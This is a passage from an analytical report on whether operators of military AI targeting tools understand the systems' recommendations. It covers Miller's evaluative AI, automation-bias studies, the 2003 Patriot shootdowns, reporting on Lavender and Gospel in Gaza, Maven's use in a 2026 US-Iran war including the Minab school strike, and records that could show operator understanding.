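Miller draws a more radical conclusion from the disappointing results. He thinks the problem starts with the recommendation itself, because people fix on the system's answer and an explanation mostly gives them reasons to keep it. Even an explanation of why the system chose one answer over another supports the system's choice, without giving the user the case for the alternative.

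Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, leaves out the recommendation. The software may narrow down the possibilities, but the person decides which to examine, and the software sets out the evidence for and against each of those. In his example, a doctor faces seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion, and the software highlights the three that are reasonably likely. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, the software lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask the same about melanoma.

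He bases this on research into how experts decide. People tend to form an early idea and then look for information that bears on it, and good decision-makers look for information that would prove it wrong. In one study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller describes, those who clung to their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best settled on a diagnosis quickly and then tried to disprove it.

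For the vehicle at the edge of the wood, such a system might highlight "launcher" and "fuel tanker" as worth considering, instead of reporting a launcher with 91 percent confidence. If the operator asked about the launcher, the system would show the long tube and four axles as evidence for it and, as evidence against it, that a radio receiver working at the time had picked up nothing. The operator would have to ask about the tanker too to learn that the tube and axles fit it almost equally well.

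This would change the comprehension test. Without a recommendation, a board could not ask Singh's "why" and would instead ask the operator for the evidence for and against the object being a launcher, which seems a better question. The operator would still need to know the system's inputs and shortcomings, because the evidence comes from the same detectors and databases.

Miller admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation. He intends it for infrequent decisions with moderate or high stakes, where somebody has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may remain the best approach for decisions at scale. Targeting decisions have high stakes, but there is often too little time to explore the options. The approach is also hard to apply at the start of the process, because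 an army searching 10,000 vehicles needs something to choose the few hundred that people will look at, and putting a vehicle on that list already suggests that it might be a target. The proposal fits the later stages better, when staff have a few candidates and a folder on each.

*Explainable AI is Dead* is a position paper and reports no trial of evaluative AI. One experiment with language models comes fairly close to testing it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims. Workers who saw a model's explanation were about as accurate as those who saw search results, and faster, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. The researchers then had the model generate arguments for and against each claim. This reduced the over-reliance,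 but people still did not do significantly better than those who read the search results.

That modestly supports Miller and more strongly supports evidence trails. The search results were passages that someone else had written and the reader could judge directly. When a model generates arguments for both sides, both come from one source, and if both are fluent, the reader needs some other knowledge to decide between them.

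### Why the findings conflict

These results look less contradictory when we compare what each group could do with the information it received. The pilots of unmanned vehicles had the commander's intent and could check the agent's reasoning against it. The students at Fort Sill had a general reason for errors but nothing to compare it with. Bansal and colleagues' volunteers had an argument for an answer, but they found the argument about as hard to judge as the original question. Information helped people find mistakes when it gave them something to check and they had the means to check it. Otherwise, it mostly raised or lowered their trust in the machine.

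This interpretation rests on a few studies that differ in many other respects, and nobody seems to have tested it on targeting software. If it is right, it favours answers about the particular target, like the one the second operator gave about the launcher. It gives much less support to courses that teach a system's limitations in general, which most official policies require.

The experiments also produced different results because they measured different things. Trust, reliance, prediction and accuracy can change independently, as the apartment price experiment showed, and researchers who report "better understanding" may have measured only one of them. Task difficulty matters too. Holbrook and colleagues made their task hard enough that people doubted their own eyes and therefore deferred. An operator with a clear image and plenty of experience might not defer.

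### How far the results apply to combat

Most of the participants were students or people recruited online, and none of their mistakes hurt anyone. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies with trained personnel. Their participants said they took the task seriously, but a person who switches an answer in a simulation risks only being wrong, whereas an analyst may have to defend the decision to an investigator.

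The bias could run in either direction. Trained analysts know more about vehicles and should find it easier to contradict a detector, and accountability may make them more careful. But they work when tired, under threat and with a commander waiting, and military organisations teach people to act on what they receive from others. An hour-long experiment also cannot show how analysts behave after the software has been right nearly every time for six months.

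Feedback is another large difference. Miller cites a review by Schulze and Hertwig, which found that many well-known biases shrink when people can practise a task, gather information for themselves and see how their choices turn out. Laboratory studies that ask one-off questions might therefore make people look worse than they are, but they could equally make targeting analysts look better than they are, because the analyst who confirmed Christo's rating may never learn whether it was right. Holbrook and colleagues withheld feedback, which was one of the more realistic features of their design.

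Laboratory tasks also test one person working with one machine. In a real targeting chain, intelligence staff, a legal adviser and a validation board review the target after the analyst does. Any of them might catch an error the analyst missed, or each might assume that someone else has checked. Experiments on individuals can't show which happens more often.

Studies with military participants tend to be small or to address a different question. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* used twelve soldiers to examine how infantrymen decide under time pressure whether to fire. In a group that size, ordinary differences between individuals can easily hide the effect of better information. Tossell and colleagues studied cadets in a realistic setting, but the cadets' average age was 19, and the researchers tested their moral judgment, not their ability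 to spot a wrong target.

A direct test of Singh's assumption would not be hard to design. An army could take several hundred old recommendations that it now knows to be right or wrong, and randomly assign serving analysts to three groups. The first group would see only the recommendations. The second would first take a course on the system's shortcomings. The third would also have to explain each recommendation, including its inputs and their age, before accepting it. Analysts would have three minutes for some cases and an hour for others, and the army would count how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted. If the third group rejected more of the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones, the result would provide the evidence that the comprehension test now lacks.

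## What inquiries and reporting show about operators in the field

No army appears to have published a trial of that kind. Outsiders' knowledge of operators in real wars comes from accident inquiries, insiders who talked to journalists, and officials describing their own procedures. Few of these accounts were meant to establish what an operator understood, so readers usually have to infer it from details recorded for other reasons.

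### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best documented case is Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them using programmed rules rather than machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry into the first of these. On the night of 22 March, the Tornado had just begun its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder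 should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The system used simple logic to classify an object as a hostile missile, based on its flight profile and some other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

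The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on how to recognise a false alarm. The Ministry of Defence summary doesn't record whether anyone had told this crew how broad the criteria were.

The crew also had poor information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They could check the encrypted IFF code but had not loaded the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Tornado's transponder had almost certainly failed, probably because it lost power, and the airmen had no cockpit warning of the failure.

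If asked in a comprehension test why the system had flagged the object, a member of this crew might have answered that it was descending towards the battery and wasn't replying to the IFF signal. That would have been a faithful account of the system's reasons, and a lenient examiner would have accepted it. But it leaves out the most likely innocent explanation, that a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder looks the same when it comes in to land. The answer could also have made the case sound stronger than it was. The missing reply was already one of the reasons for the classification, so a crew who treated it as confirmation would have counted it twice.

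The case is therefore good evidence for the part of Singh's test that concerns shortcomings, and it suggests that a readable rule doesn't protect anyone by itself. It is weaker evidence that a better-informed crew would have held fire, because the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and even people who knew all about false alarms might have launched. However, the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

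A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole war. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But the operating procedure was largely automatic and suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

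Those numbers should have affected how much a crew trusted an alarm. If the system had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly one alarm in three would have been false. For anti-radiation missiles the share may have been far higher, since the task force's summary mentions no Iraqi missile of that type. A crew trained to trust the software would have had little reason to consider how many alarms might be false.

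The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also criticised the encrypted IFF system, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the weak links between air defence units. An operator who knew about those exercises would have known that a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. However, the task force admitted that the data were often too limited to determine the exact causes of these accidents.

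Other investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and described the shooting as "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder among several causes, starting with Patriot's classification criteria. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly study of military accidents, uses the Patriot shootings as an example of flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.

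The US Army also commissioned a study of the crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that in 2004 the general in charge of air defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate his concerns about a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, led the study and later wrote about it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, summarises the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

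That conclusion fits the British findings better than blaming careless operators does. The crew trusted the system because the army had trained them to. Kwik and van Engers point out that too little effort went into finding Patriot's weaknesses beforehand, which places the failure even earlier. A comprehension test given to the crew that night would have come too late to fix the criteria, load the missing codes or deliver the radios.

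### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

For Gaza there is no published inquiry of this kind, and the two main accounts contradict each other.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. The investigation was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. A separate system, Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

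The officers described a cursory review. In the first weeks of the war, some of them spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike. They mainly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Nobody required them to find out why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence behind the rating.

They also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90 percent of the time. The wrongly marked people reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

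If the officers are right, the reviewers fail all three parts of Singh's test for an individual target. They didn't look at the inputs, they couldn't say what had produced the rating, and their check barely addressed the system's known shortcomings. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 are not militants. If half of those 100 are women, confirming that each target is a man removes 50 mistakes and leaves 50. If the mistakes are mostly men who share a militant's name or carry a militant's old phone, the check removes hardly any. A reviewer who knew the common errors would have asked who was carrying the phone.

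The army did have a checked record, which resembles the other sense of "why". Ninety percent would be high by most of the legal standards described earlier, but the sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government, and a person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. The rate also comes from the same unnamed officers, and outsiders can't tell what it covers without the sample and the definition of a correct result.

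The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the military's additional restrictions.

According to Israeli descriptions of the procedure, AI is used only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage. Staff later corroborate the information, and legal advisers check both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. A commander evaluating a possible target should start from the underlying sensor data, the times of the pictures and the intercepted communications, then apply professional judgment. A commander who did all this would know more about the inputs than Singh asks for, including their age.

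The two accounts are partly compatible, because one mostly concerns rules and the other concerns practice. The directive could exist, and the officers could have ignored it under pressure or served in a unit that worked differently from others. The accounts do conflict directly over what Lavender is, but how people used it matters more than what it is called. If a database ranks people and staff treat a high rank as a reason to strike, the staff need to know what raised that rank.

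In 2023, the military said its aim for Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high rate of agreement could mean that the software is excellent, or that people have stopped disagreeing with it, as many did in the drone experiment, where the advice was random. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the person identifies the target before seeing the recommendation.

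In a 2024 review of what was known about both systems, Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is hard to identify the precise role of such software in any particular attack without privileged access. They treat their cases as signs of a trend, and that seems the right way to use the Lavender reporting too. The reporting is a detailed allegation from people who say they did the work, and if it is accurate, it describes almost exactly what the comprehension test is meant to prevent. It can't show how many of the strikes in Gaza followed a review like the one it describes.

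### Maven in the war with Iran

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first large test of Maven with a language model in it. According to War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System, which was built by the American software company Palantir and runs Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN's Sean Lyngaas cites several unnamed sources familiar with US operations who said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Neither account distinguishes targets that Claude found from those it only ranked or summarised.

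Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, described one army artillery targeter in an interview summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). He was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, and could see little of why the machine had flagged them.

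On that description, he would fail the part of the test about decision logic. GZERO Media's summary omits his name, when this happened, whether he was in a war or an exercise, and how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. It also doesn't explain what "accept" did. In a system that moves detections through several stages, accepting one might only send it to a colleague for closer examination, which would be much less alarming than authorising a strike.

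The man's account is still useful evidence because he describes a change in himself. Repeated checks showing that the system was reliable would give a sceptic good reason to accept more of its flags, but simply getting used to it would not. His clicking would look the same to an observer in either case. Someone could tell which had happened by asking him what kind of flag he would still refuse.

American officials respond to such stories by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

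Both statements could be true of the artillery targeter. He was human, he made a decision each time he clicked, and the army could hold him responsible for it. The comprehension test is about what he knew when he clicked, and neither statement covers that. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came closer to the question when he told CNN that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

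Figures on speed suggest that reviewers may have had little time, but they call for caution. The War on the Rocks commentary divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That would be the time available only if one team made every decision in turn. With 20 teams working in parallel, each decision could take almost half an hour, and staff may have reviewed many fixed targets before the war started. The figure measures tempo, and nobody has published how long reviewers in this war spent on each decision.

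General Michael Kurilla, who built up the system when he led Central Command, has said it could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. He thinks AI gives commanders a more coherent picture drawn from hundreds of thousands of data points. He may well be right, and a clearer picture could help an operator explain a target. But a summary can also move the operator further from the sources, and Kurilla doesn't say whether users opened them.

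The people using Maven may also have to learn a new model's faults. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to fast-track the move of all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. A targeter who had spent several months learning which questions Claude answered badly would have to start again with its replacement, unless testers had already found that model's faults.

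On 16 September, witnesses raised these worries at a hearing in Washington on the human rights implications of military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing and announced it in the official notice *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Their warning is consistent with the experiments on automation bias and with Manson's story, but it is an argument about risk and can't establish what any operator in Iran knew.

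### The school in Minab

Much of the public debate about AI in this war concerns the 28 February attack on an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, although officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some of its staff knew within hours that American missiles were responsible.

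The most authoritative published finding comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. It concluded in September that American forces had not made every feasible check on whether the school was a military target, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission considered that this "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The finding on checks concerns the duty of verification and would apply whatever tools the staff had used. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction.

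The Pentagon appears to have published no findings on the Iranian school strike. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that Hegseth announced a command investigation in March, under a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". By autumn, unnamed officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation was still under way.

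More is known about the targeting data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

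The Los Angeles Times also reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site. It isn't clear that a review would have caught the mistake. Like the account of the 2019 note, these details come from unnamed people, but anyone can check the satellite pictures.

The claims about AI have much weaker support. The officials said staff had entered the site into Maven without correcting its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. They also said some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

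A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Adding it would be sensible whatever caused the strike, so it isn't an admission.

These claims can look better supported than they are, because several people have repeated them. The Straits Times attributes the finding of "over-reliance" on AI to Bloomberg, and Bloomberg's account closely resembles the one in the Los Angeles Times. In a September letter, three senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. Someone who counted the newspapers and the letter as separate confirmations would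 make the same mistake as the operator who counted the detector, the summary and the priority list that way.

No public finding has established that AI played a part in the strike. The officials' account comes from people close to the investigation and may be right, but it doesn't identify which component of Maven recommended the school, what the staff saw on their screens or whether the result would have been different without the software. An old database entry can also mislead people who work from paper. Until the Pentagon's report or something equally detailed is available, Minab can't be used as evidence for or against the comprehension test, or to support any other conclusion about AI.

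### What each kind of source can prove

Inquiries have the best access to evidence. The British investigators of the Tornado shootdown had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. From these they could establish what symbol the missile crew saw and roughly how long the crew had to react. Inquiries are less reliable about what people understood, because witnesses testify already knowing that the target was friendly and may be punished for the wrong answer.

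The organisation that runs an inquiry also influences what it examines. *Machine Failing* recounts that after the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, the US Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. If the first inquiry had been the only one, the sailors would have seemed not to understand their equipment, and no one would have asked whether they could have understood it.

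Inquiries, however thorough, also can't show how often understanding prevents mistakes. Armed forces hold them after disasters and hardly ever investigate cases in which an operator recognised a fuel tanker and rejected the system's flag.

Insiders can reveal practices that don't appear in official procedures. If even one of the six officers is telling the truth about the 20-second reviews, such reviews happened. Their agreement makes the account more credible, but perhaps less than six independent accounts would, since people from the same unit may have seen the same events or heard the same stories. Readers can't judge an unnamed source's access or motives and have to rely on the journalist's judgment. A handful of witnesses also can't establish how common such reviews were across an army.

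An official statement is good evidence of what the rules are but poor evidence that anyone followed them. The Israeli military's account of its procedure is useful because it commits the military to a standard that an inspector could hold it to. A general assurance that humans decide is even weaker evidence of compliance, because it would be true even if every operator accepted every recommendation without reading it.

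### Records that would show understanding

Better evidence would have to come from records that the staff or the software made at the time. The War on the Rocks commentary cites an American precedent, the review of a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The author worries that nobody could do this for an AI system whose process for nominating targets no one can follow.

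That worry is partly justified, because investigators may never recover the exact cause of a network's output. But to find out what the operator knew, they need what was on the screen, the sources and the operator's own reasons, rather than that cause.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of what the screen displayed, with times | What information the operator had, and for how long | Whether they took it in |
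| The source and date of every input | Whether anyone could have seen that the data were old | Whether the operator noticed |
| The software version and the warnings issued with it | Which shortcomings the army had told its staff about | Whether they remembered them |
| A log of the pictures and reports the operator opened | Whether they looked past the label | What they made of the contents |
| The operator's reasons, written before approval | What they believed about this target, and any doubts | Whether those reasons drove the decision |
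| Rejected recommendations, with the reasons | Whether they could tell good flags from bad ones | Mistakes that nobody discovered |
| Later evidence of what the target was | Whether the operator was right | Whether they were right by luck |

No single row is enough to show that an analyst accepted flags without checking them. Suppose a log shows that an analyst accepted 180 flags in an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The analyst might have studied the same sites all week and been confirming that nothing had changed. That explanation becomes hard to believe if the log also shows that they entered the same sentence as the reason for all 180 flags and opened the source pictures for only four.

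The operator's written reasons are probably the most valuable record, provided they are written before the outcome is known. In the Tornado case, nobody could have expected a crew under apparent attack to write in the last minute, "descending towards us, no IFF reply, haven't ruled out a friendly aircraft". But the crew could have written a few sentences at the start of the shift about what commonly causes false alarms, and investigators would then know whether anyone had told them. When staff put a building on a target list days ahead, there is usually time for a proper note about the target itself.

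Staff will learn to write whatever explanation satisfies the form. An inspector could guard against this by taking a random sample of approvals, covering the names and asking a second analyst to match each explanation to its target. If the explanations would fit any target in the sample, the analyst will do no better than chance, and the operators will have shown only that they can fill in the form. The inspector should also sample rejections, because an operator who understands the system will have rejected some of its high-confidence recommendations for reasons a colleague can check.

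Much of this information could be collected without extra work. In a public demonstration that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders. Software that passes a target from one person to the next could record what each of them saw and opened. Whether Maven keeps such a record isn't public. If inspectors general get the unrestricted access the senators have requested for them, they could ask for any logs of the flags the artillery targeter accepted and find out how often he had opened the evidence for a flag.
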